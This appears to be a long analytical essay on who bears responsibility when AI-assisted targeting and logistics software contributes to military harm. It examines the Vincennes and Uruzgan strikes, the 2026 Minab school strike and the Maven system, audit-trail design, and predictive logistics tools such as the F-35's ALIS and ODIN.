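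The hardest case is a warning that the summary screen doesn't show, because the colonel's responsibility may depend on how a designer laid out the screen. She can easily find a note two clicks away if she has reason to look for it. But if the summary screen is well designed, she will tend to assume it shows everything that matters, as her superiors trained her to do.

Information dismissed by staff raises a different difficulty, because commanders rely on their staff to discard most of what comes in. The colonel can't reread everything her analysts reject, but she can require them to send her any unresolved sign that a target is civilian, and to write down why they rejected it. A commander who has made that rule and checked that people follow it has a good defense if an analyst breaks it.

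Commanders can be disciplined for failures that criminal law doesn't cover. DKI APCSS notes that a US Navy captain can lose her command if her crew negligently causes a collision with another ship while she is asleep in her cabin, because she was responsible for training the people on the bridge. The same reasoning would let a superior remove the colonel for running a headquarters that routinely ignored warnings, even if she never saw one. In practice, armed forces have applied this reasoning inconsistently.

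### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its radar detected Iran Air Flight 655, which had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Both airliners and fighter jets used the Bandar Abbas airport. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced combat system.

Sailors in the ship's combat centre reported that the aircraft was transmitting a military code and descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers had warnings radioed to it, received no reply and authorised two missiles about seven minutes after it took off. All 290 people on board died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry examined the recorded data and found that the aircraft had been climbing steadily on a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code.

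The correct altitude was in the system, but the large screens in front of Rogers did not show it, so other people had to read numbers from smaller displays and tell him. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had probably led the crew to distort what the system showed. This resembles the second row of the table, except that people were also telling Rogers the wrong information. He had only minutes to decide and thought he was defending his ship, so he could feasibly check very little.

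The Navy punished nobody. Fogarty recommended no action against Rogers, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a senior US military decoration, for his time in command. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the strict responsibility that the Navy expects of a captain who is asleep in her cabin.

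### The Uruzgan air strike

The decision-makers in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, had much more time. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US drone crew in Nevada began following three vehicles they suspected of carrying fighters towards American special forces. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported seeing children. The crew doubted them, and the reports of children became reports of adolescents. The commander on the ground believed the vehicles were full of men of fighting age.

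After about four hours, helicopters attacked the convoy and stopped only when their crews noticed women among the survivors. The passengers were civilians. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23, including two small boys.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's inquiry, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the drone crew. He also criticised command posts for failing to analyse the convoy's behaviour and pass on evidence that it was not a threat. By the time of the attack, the vehicles were several miles from the special forces and had been driving away from them. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. The Air Force said it had disciplined the drone crew but did not say how, and nobody faced a court-martial.

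The reports of children had passed through several people, much as in the third row of the table. Four hours was long enough for someone in the chain to question the analysts directly, let the convoy drive on, or send troops to stop it. Good information therefore made the people in Uruzgan more responsible than it made Rogers, because they had time to use it. The hours of video may also have misled them, since people can feel they understand a scene when they have mainly been interpreting it through one assumption.

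### When more information makes checking harder

The drone crew also had to watch video while handling radio calls and dozens of typed messages, and military officials later blamed information overload. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems* on the ICRC's blog, adds that once fast decisions become normal, staff who stop to verify a result may face pressure from colleagues to keep up.

Warnings can add to the overload. Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 proposed targets, 20 of which are civilian. Its software correctly flags 18 of these but also wrongly flags 30 per cent of the other targets. Of the 312 warnings, fewer than 6 per cent are correct, and an officer would soon find them annoying. If he dismissed them all, he would be right about 94 per cent of the time but would approve 18 civilian targets that the software had caught.

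Even so, spending ten minutes on each warning would take 52 officer-hours, or about seven officers working one eight-hour shift. A headquarters able to attack 1,000 targets could probably spare them. Overload may excuse an officer who misses one warning among so many, but it is a poor excuse for the commander who decided how many people would review them.

Opaque models cause problems even when there is plenty of time. Klaus notes that users often can't see why a model recommends something, which makes its mistakes hard to find. If the colonel sees only a confidence score of 0.94, she learns very little about the building. She would learn more by asking for the supporting image. If the system can't provide one and she has no other way to check, she should give the score less weight, even if it is high.

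Secrecy also limits what the colonel can check. An intelligence agency may have a source inside the town who knows about the clinic, but withhold the report from a brigade headquarters to protect that person. The armed force then has the information in one sense, but the colonel has no practical way to get it. The Lieber Institute's article makes a similar point about drone operators, who could hardly be expected to exceed their authority to find hidden target data. Whether their beliefs were reasonable might depend on how people higher up had selected the targets. The agency could solve much of the colonel's problem by issuing an instruction not to strike the building, while keeping the source secret.

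### The incentive not to look

A commander who connects another database may receive more warnings that she can be blamed for failing to act on. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, she would generally be safer leaving it unconnected, because the judges did not punish commanders merely for failing to acquire knowledge. The ICC's defence of mistake could create a similar incentive to avoid information when she gives orders herself. Piątkowski notes that the final Rome Statute does not include "wilful blindness", the idea that people who deliberately avoid learning a fact should not benefit from their ignorance. The Lieber Institute wants the court to accept only reasonable mistakes, which would deny the defence to a commander who avoided information on purpose.

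Few commanders would refuse a radar feed because of what a court might say later, since more data about the enemy helps them win battles and protect their troops. The danger is selective ignorance. A headquarters might connect all its target-finding sensors within a week but leave the list of clinics until next year, without anyone deciding to avoid it. The resulting map would show far more reasons to strike than reasons not to.

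The judgment against List offers a partial remedy, since it treated a commander's failure to obtain complete information as a breach of duty that he could not use in his defence. Armed forces can apply the same idea through discipline. If regulations require a commander to connect the current no-strike list before using fusion software for targeting, leaving it out becomes an offence even if no attack goes wrong, so she would be safer consulting the information than avoiding it.

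### What an audit trail should record

An audit trail is the stored record of what a system received, displayed and recommended, and of what people did with it. Even a complete audit trail does not by itself settle who is responsible. DKI APCSS separates traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. It also warns that computer-generated scores and approvals can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a procedure authorised the violence and that they did not choose it. A well-kept audit trail could strengthen that feeling.

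The *Vincennes* case shows that a good record is not enough to hold a commander accountable. The Aegis data established the aircraft's real course and altitude, but the authorities disciplined nobody. In Uruzgan, typed messages and cockpit recordings helped to show who had doubted the reports of children, and some officers received reprimands. In both cases, senior officials decided how to act on the evidence. Similarly, the reported warnings about the school in Minab can lead to accountability only if someone with authority acts on them.

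Much of what an inquiry needs is also missing from an ordinary computer log. Aegis recorded what the sensors detected, but investigators still had to ask sailors what they had seen and said. For the colonel's strike, a list of inputs and a final approval would prove only that she clicked a button. A useful record would include:

- the source and date of every report behind the marker, and whether one report copied another
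- the exact screen each person saw, including what the summary left out
- the software version, alert threshold and connected databases, with the names of those who chose them
- every warning, who dismissed it and why
- the options the system offered, and any that staff removed
- how many other proposals were waiting, and how long the colonel spent on this one
- any later update, and whether it reached someone who could stop the attack

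The armed force would also need to keep a working copy of the software as it was that night, so investigators could test what the colonel would have seen with a different threshold. People outside her headquarters should hold the records, so nobody involved in the strike can alter them.

Suppose the trail shows that the proposal arrived at 3.52 with fourteen others, that she viewed the summary for forty seconds, and that the fourteen-month-old inspection date was in a linked file she never opened. How much this counts against her depends partly on what other commanders do. If records from other headquarters show that only 2 per cent of commanders open that file, the main fault probably lies in the screen or the training, but if 90 per cent open it, she has much more to explain. Investigators can make this comparison only if the armed force keeps records of routine approvals as well as disastrous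 ones.

A full record can prove that the colonel opened a file, but not that she read or understood it. Once officers know that investigators will check which files they opened, some will open every file for a few seconds to protect themselves. Investigators should therefore also ask the colonel to explain her reasons, and compare her explanation with the record.

The record is also useful before anyone goes on trial. In a review quoted by the Asser Institute, the ICRC librarian Charlotte Mohr agrees that hindsight should stay out of the courtroom, but argues that it belongs in the war room, where learning from mistakes saves lives. Fogarty's inquiry used hindsight this way when it recommended making altitude easier to see on the ship's large screens. An armed force that searched its audit trails for warnings that staff had wrongly dismissed could identify the next clinic at risk before a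 missile hit it. Its commanders would then find it harder to claim that another mistake of the same kind was unforeseeable.

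## Who answers for the strike on the school in Minab?

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, closely resembles the colonel's strike on the clinic. An old intelligence record still listed the building as military, although an analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials. The fullest accounts are two CNN reports from July 2026 and a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times carried. Bloomberg's main sources took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. Their account may well be right, but outsiders can't check what they left out or whether they were protecting their own offices.

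### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps inside one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that archived copies of the school's website placed the school next to the Guard Corps compound.

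The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had labelled the building a legitimate military target. Just Security traces the label to the time when the site was part of the naval base. Bloomberg's sources say that an analyst noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The US government therefore kept the wrong label for almost seven years after recording the information that should have corrected it.

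The age of the imagery is harder to establish. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image of that age would date from about 2019, a year after commercial pictures showed the painted walls and the pitch. The image may have been older than reported, or too coarse for someone not looking for a school to recognise one.

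### The days before the attack

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Talks with Iran had just collapsed, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* cites a Washington Post report that hundreds of locations had been added to the lists of possible targets in the preceding weeks, though it was unclear whether the school was among them.

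Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard Corps's navy was high on their list. Bloomberg's sources say that the Minab site entered the Maven Smart System with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier wars, to several minutes.

The most serious allegation against commanders comes from CNN's sources, as reported by SAN. Three people familiar with the decisions said that the Pentagon's targeting systems contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. This does not show that any one officer read a warning attached to the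 Minab file. An officer who waived hundreds of warnings at once would have knowingly taken a risk, but would have known less about this building than one who opened its record and ignored the warning.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target in turn. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage, which suggests that each reviewer accepted the label from the one before.

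Central Command's civilian-harm team might have questioned the label, but nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, according to Bloomberg's sources. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon set up a civilian-harm programme in 2022, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, and that the administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources attributed the missing review partly to the cuts and partly to officials' decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never compulsory.

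### The strike and the dead

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on the morning of Saturday 28 February, while children were inside. Hossniyeh Salem, a preschool teacher, told the investigative outlet Drop Site News that she heard two sounds at the same moment and then an explosion very close by. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reprints her account. A munitions consultant who studied images for Reuters also thought the strikes on the school and the base were simultaneous or nearly so. But a photo caption published by Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. The interval matters because of the duty to cancel an attack on civilians. If the strikes were simultaneous, nobody could have cancelled the second after the first hit, but 40 minutes might have been enough time.

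The death toll is also disputed. On 11 March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the lower count that Minab's prosecutor announced in April, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) uses the figures from Iranian state media.

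| Origin of the figure | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, early March | Not given | 150 students | Stewart and Ali |
| The Intercept, 11 March | At least 175 | Not given | Turse |
| Iranian state media | 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) | 168 | The New Arab |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 students | DeCamp |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | SAN |
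| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

The prosecutor's count is the easiest to check because the prosecutor specified who died: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand questioned in Fox News why 65 boys would have been in a girls' school. If the prosecutor is right, boys also attended the school and were most of the children killed. The US government has not confirmed any figure.

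### Did AI choose the school?

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* quotes the letter.

Officials had told The New York Times (2026) the day before that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that they thought it was a common, if sometimes devastating, human error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. These reports appeared before the inquiry had examined the targeting process in detail. In September, Bloomberg's sources, who had seen more of the evidence, said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven.

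Accounts of what the AI did in the wider campaign also differ. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Anthropic's language model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps intelligence officers find points of interest. The disagreement may partly be about wording, since a program that ranks sites already in a database could be said to "suggest" them.

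People had listed the Minab site as a military facility years earlier, so no AI was needed to discover it. Maven may have moved the old record quickly up the list and made the result look more thoroughly checked than it was. Bloomberg's sources said some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the sources could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for data quality or "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows Maven caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract.

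The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile, because staff should not have needed Maven to find stale records if the Pentagon's systems were already warning about them. The New Arab reports that the warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets. They may never have appeared in Maven, in which case officers later in the process could have taken the absence of a warning to mean that a record was current. Or the same people may have seen the warnings and carried on. Much of the fault would lie with whoever connected the systems in the first case, and with the commanders in the second. A stored copy of what each person saw on screen would probably show which explanation is right.

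After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Their existence shows that software can do this kind of check, but not that Palantir had promised to provide it before February. Companies often fix a product after an accident without having been legally at fault. The change also creates a new hazard, because staff now have a good reason to expect warnings from Maven, although there is no public figure for how many stale records it still misses.

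### Who knew, and who could have found out

The DIA had the most time to prevent the mistake. Its label was wrong for roughly a decade, and somebody in the intelligence services had seen the evidence. The analyst who logged the changes in 2019 may have thought that was enough. Anyone who knew that the two systems did not share data had more reason to worry, but about thousands of records, not this one in particular. Officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg that they were examining why nobody had updated the classification. It will be difficult to hold an individual to account for that failure, because people change posts every few years and the usual time limit for a court-martial is five years.

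In defense of the targeting staff, Semafor's report argues that they had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. But that comparison would have helped, and the school was also visible in public sources. About seven officers on duty around the clock could have spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day, and Central Command could surely have found that many. A junior analyst with a queue of files could not have brought in those officers, so whoever set the queue is mainly to blame for a check that was missed because nobody had time to do it.

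Commanders had the power to drop or postpone a target. If CNN's sources are right, some commanders knew that part of the list was based on old records. Their best argument is that the opening attack depended on surprise, and that delay could have led to American deaths. This may justify attacking that day, but it hardly explains why a fixed building with an old file had to be on the first day's list. They would have lost little by removing it, since the compound would still have been there the next morning. SAN identifies the people who bypassed the warnings only as "senior military commanders", and outsiders cannot tell which of them approved this target or what was on the screen at the time.

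Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active" Guard Corps cruise missile base. But United Nations investigators found that it was a civilian building and that there was no evidence of military use on the day of the strike, according to *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. Even if Cooper is right, a school does not become a lawful target because of what surrounds it. Knowing that children were inside the perimeter would have been a reason for more checks.

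President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth probably knew nothing about the building, but they knew about the pace they had demanded and the staff they had cut. Allam's sources, current and former officials, say the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Their claim covers many strikes, and Bloomberg found it unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about this one. I think a proper review probably would have, because mapping the civilians around a target means looking for places such as schools. Hegseth could answer that commanders were free to ask for more time or a shorter target list, but that answer is weaker because officials also kept the remaining civilian-harm staff out of the planning.

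Palantir could have learned what officers expected of Maven through its staff at Central Command in Tampa, who keep the software running. Several former senior military officials now work for the company, some of them with high-level clearances at the headquarters. If any of these employees heard officers say that Maven would catch stale files, they could have quickly corrected the misunderstanding. Nobody has publicly shown that they heard it. If they did and said nothing, the company would be much harder to defend, whatever its contract says.

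State responsibility is simpler because the missiles were American and the United States is responsible for what its forces do, whichever office made the mistake. Its leaders have not publicly accepted that responsibility. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that US forces had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources, but Trump at first blamed Iran. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* quotes him as telling reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In July he told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

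### What the UN investigators concluded

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published a non-binding report on this strike and another that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property, according to Hindustan Times.

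The word "indiscriminate" can mislead here, since the mission also found that the school was "the intended point of impact". The missiles apparently hit where their operators aimed them. The mission faulted the attackers for not doing everything feasible to verify what was there, and said this failure "went beyond negligence". That sounds like recklessness, which the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted as a sufficient mental state for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC mostly does not.

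Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* makes a stronger argument. It holds that the failure to take precautions was so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that the targeting staff could hardly deny having at least consciously accepted the risk. I find this persuasive for anyone who saw a warning and waived it, but much less so for a reviewer who trusted the label, since people can carelessly miss an obvious risk without accepting it. The reported high confidence at each stage would help such a reviewer's defence.

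The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran alone had committed war crimes in the conflict. She did not address whether anyone had checked the building.

### Which courts could hear a case

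A US court-martial could try any service member involved if someone in the armed forces first brought charges. Dereliction of duty would be much easier to prove than a war crime. US federal prosecutors could in principle pursue civilians, although a 2024 Supreme Court ruling gives presidents broad immunity for official acts. If victims' relatives sued the government or Palantir in a US court, they would face the rule barring claims over wartime combat, which defeated the lawsuit by families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

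The ICC has no jurisdiction at present because neither Iran nor the United States is a member. Iran could accept the court's authority by making a special declaration, but that would also expose its own officials to investigation. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral. Iran has sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty, but the United States withdrew from the treaty after a dispute over sanctions, so Iran would now need another basis for a claim.

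Iranian courts could try Americans for a crime committed in Iran, but almost certainly in the defendants' absence. Some other countries allow their courts to try foreigners for serious war crimes committed abroad, usually if the suspect is present, so a retired US officer might one day risk arrest by travelling to one of them. Senior officials could claim immunity, and any prosecutor would need evidence held mostly by the United States.

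### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's investigation slowed after a quick start. Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two parts of a battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. In that part, analysts, generally from the DIA, study all the available intelligence to explain what happened.

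CNN's sources disagreed about the reason. One said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. This is plausible, since two teams questioning the same people can damage a case. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The director of the DIA later lost his job. Both reasons could have played a part.

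Central Command also restricted the interviews to a few officers, even though commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used the lessons. An official told CNN that work continued after the findings arrived in April because the mistakes went back years. Cooper had ordered the investigation, and the findings went back to the command he leads. An outside general led the investigation, but the command that carried out the attack still controls much of what happens next.

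In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon personnel that the report would stay unpublished at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg only that the investigation was ongoing. Bloomberg's sources had described it as all but complete for months. Its official status could matter in law, because a draft House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and that period would not begin while the investigation remained officially open. The Senate's draft also sought to compel the report's release, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October.

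Members of Congress have tried other routes. Senate Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked in July for the findings within a week, as Stewart and Ali reported, and more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October. In November the Republican congressman Thomas Massie forced a vote on impeaching Hegseth. One of the eight articles of impeachment concerned the protection of civilians and cited the school. The House voted 211 to 204 on 10 November to send the resolution to a committee, which in practice killed it without settling whether the Minab strike was lawful. Hegseth called the charges "partisan policy disagreements", according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. In The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026), he argues that impeachment would punish "warriors"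 and civilian leaders for lawful operations.

A Pentagon memo of 3 March also cut off support for congressional visits to Central Command's region unless Hegseth personally approved them. Senators from both parties have since had requests refused, according to an Atlantic article that 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) summarises. When that summary appeared on 22 November, the Pentagon had still not said why its missiles hit the school. Press accounts of the inquiry up to then mention no reprimand, dismissal or charge, although military discipline can remain confidential. In January, Democrats take control of both chambers and of the committees that can subpoena the report.

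## What do autonomous logistics systems decide?

The colonel also approved a resupply plan at four in the morning. The plan delayed a delivery of blood because software had forecast a quiet day for one battalion. The software estimated what each battalion would need, assigned the trucks and steered them. Similar programs predict when equipment will break down.

Much of the writing on this subject describes what people hope these systems will do. Predictive logistics means forecasting which parts will fail, or what units will need before they ask for it. *Predictive Logistics is the Way of the Future* (Mohan, 2025) lists what such software "can" do for the US Army, then names obstacles such as isolated databases and systems that don't work together. Mohan was acting head of the Army's supply and maintenance command, and his article opened an issue of Army Sustainment (2025) about the battlefield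 of 2040. *Moving With Less Exposure* (Solis, 2026) describes an Army network of coordinated driverless trucks and drones in the past tense, as if it already existed, but names no unit that has one.

### Forecasting demand

In the simplest case, a system decides when to reorder by forecasting demand from past consumption. Suppose a unit uses 40 tonnes of supplies a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, so it uses between 30 and 50 tonnes on about two days in three. Deliveries take three days, during which the unit uses 120 tonnes on average. If each day's use is independent of the others, the standard deviation over three days is 10 times the square root of 3, or about 17.3 tonnes.

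The commander wants a 95 per cent service level, meaning that 95 times out of 100 the stock lasts until the delivery arrives. If use follows a normal distribution, this requires a reserve of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 28 tonnes. The software therefore reorders when the stock falls to about 148 tonnes.

Then heavy fighting doubles the unit's consumption just after the order goes in. The unit can expect to need 240 tonnes before the delivery arrives, so it falls about 92 tonnes short. Its stock runs out in less than two days, and it then has none for more than 24 hours.

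Raising the service level to 99 per cent would hardly help, because the software would reorder at about 160 tonnes and the unit would still be 80 tonnes short. The 95 and 99 per cent levels both cover only ordinary variation in the records, which may come from peacetime exercises or a quiet sector. That variation may also be larger than the formula assumes, because heavy fighting tends to last several days. If use were above or below average by the same amount on all three days, a 95 per cent service level would need a reserve of about 49 tonnes.

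Once someone has chosen the service level, software can place every order without further approval. The choice of service level matters more than any single order. At 95 per cent, the unit runs short about once in every 20 deliveries, which may be acceptable for spare tyres but not for blood. A commander also has to tell the software when past consumption no longer predicts demand, which she may know days before the consumption figures show it.

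A programme that has data may not use it to forecast. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, records officials from the F-35 fighter programme saying they had historically underestimated how many spare parts the fleet needed. They also said maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, although data was available to predict the best time to order. The programme now plans to improve its modelling and spend an extra $7.3 billion on parts and repair materials by 2031. Forecasting can't solve the whole problem, because a study by the main contractor found 48 parts that suppliers cannot make fast enough.

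More ambitious planning tools are in development. At a conference in June 2026, Robert Mantz, the Pentagon official in charge of technology for supplying forces under attack, said he wants AI to help commanders judge whether they have enough supplies to begin their next operation, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026). The commander would still decide, but a forecast of shortages could persuade her to postpone an attack or leave another unit without help, even if the forecast is wrong.

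### Predicting which parts will fail

The F-35 also has the best-documented system for tracking and predicting maintenance. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). ALIS is meant to track each jet's condition and predict which parts it will need, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. Certain parts have an electronic record that includes how many hours remain before they must be replaced. If an installed part's record is missing or wrong, ALIS signals that the jet should stay on the ground.

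In practice, ALIS often grounded jets that were fit to fly. *F-35 Sustainment* (Maurer, 2020), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that staff at all five US bases it covered said part records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing, even when maintainers knew they had installed the part correctly. One base had up to 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019. Squadron leaders there commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 faulty records, any of which could have grounded it.

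The squadron leaders therefore had the final say and exercised it, though the practice varied between bases and types of part. Bad data still caused problems. One base blamed ALIS for 16,221 hours of grounding in a year, 2 per cent of the possible flying time. That figure excludes occasions when a squadron flew anyway. Staff at another base spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking by hand what ALIS should have tracked, roughly the work of three to five people.

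Some users told GAO that squadrons had become so used to ignoring alerts that they might miss a real fault. One commander normally made his maintainers correct the records before a flight, but said he would accept the risk of bad data in wartime. Accepting that risk is sensible if the maintainers can tell a lost record from a worn-out part, but it's much riskier if they have only an hour to check 20 alerts before a jet takes off.

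A system also can't learn to predict faults that nobody records. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset their mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports in its fiscal year 2025 *F-35 Lightning II* that ALIS cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots have tended to underreport them. The reliability figures therefore make the aircraft's systems look more stable than they are.

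Companies are selling newer tools. At the June conference, Shannon Judd of Amazon Web Services mentioned one called the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) and said that AI could keep making predictions where connections were poor. She was describing her company's products, and DefenseScoop's account gives no figures for how often such predictions are right.

### What replaced ALIS

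In 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), but so far ODIN has mostly been a gradual upgrade of ALIS. New servers came first. Aerotech News' *F-35 completes initial deployment of new, improved logistics hardware* (2022) reports that the first 14 sets reached F-35 sites between July 2021 and January 2022. They were 75 per cent smaller and lighter than the old ones, which makes it easier for a squadron to move them, and were designed to run both ALIS software and future ODIN programs.

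In its report for 2025, the test office still described ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance. It urged the programme to check security fixes in the ALIS software before moving it to ODIN. GAO lists updates with its original report on the redesign, *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). In one update from February 2026, GAO describes ALIS as already renamed ODIN, while in another it says the Pentagon plans to rename ALIS once the upgrade is complete.

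In April 2026 the Pentagon showed GAO that it had performance targets for ODIN and a way to measure the system's effect on the fleet. GAO had recommended performance targets for ALIS in 2014. For the more than 11 years in between, testers could tell whether a new version was better than the last one, but not whether it was good enough. GAO's updates include no results from the new measures, so it remains unclear whether ODIN grounds fewer healthy jets.

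### Allocating scarce supplies and vehicles

Allocation software that maximises a reasonable-sounding objective can leave a unit with nothing. Suppose a brigade has ten trucks that carry 5 tonnes each. A truck has a 95 per cent chance of reaching unit A and a 50 per cent chance of reaching unit B, so it delivers an expected 4.75 tonnes if sent to A and 2.5 tonnes if sent to B. If the software maximises expected tonnage, it sends all ten trucks to A and none to B, for an expected total of 47.5 tonnes.

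The commander could instead require an expected 10 tonnes for B. This takes four trucks and cuts the expected total to 38.5 tonnes. But an expected 10 tonnes is only an average. If the trucks travel separately and their risks are independent, B has about a 31 per cent chance of getting less. Making 10 tonnes almost certain takes eight trucks:

| Trucks to A | Trucks to B | Expected total (tonnes) | Expected at B (tonnes) | Chance that B gets at least 10 tonnes | Expected failed trips |
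|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 38.5 | 10 | 69% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 29.5 | 20 | 96% | 4.1 |

If the four trucks for B travel in a convoy that either arrives or fails as a whole, B has a 50 per cent chance of receiving 20 tonnes and a 50 per cent chance of receiving nothing, although the average is still 10 tonnes.

No calculation can settle which row is right. Eight trucks may be too few if B holds a bridge that the whole brigade needs, and even four may be a waste if B can withdraw tonight. The guarantee is a command decision, even if a logistics clerk types it in or a programmer sets it as the default. Counting in tonnes is also a command decision, because a box of blood weighs very little and so adds almost nothing to a plan that maximises tonnage.

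The F-35 programme already uses rules to allocate spare parts from a pool shared by the United States and its partners, and it is revising those rules. Companies have also gained some discretion. According to GAO, Pentagon reviewers found that contractors' guidance let staff distribute government property before they had authorisation, and sometimes without it.

Ukraine uses a kind of market in which units earn "e-points" for successful missions by ground robots and spend them on equipment in an online shop. By the middle of 2026, units had ordered almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots this way, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). The scheme lets units choose their equipment and rewards those that use robots well. But unless hard missions earn more points than easy ones, a brigade with dangerous routes will lose more robots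 and earn fewer points to replace them, much like unit B. Whoever sets the point values therefore helps decide which brigades get supplies.

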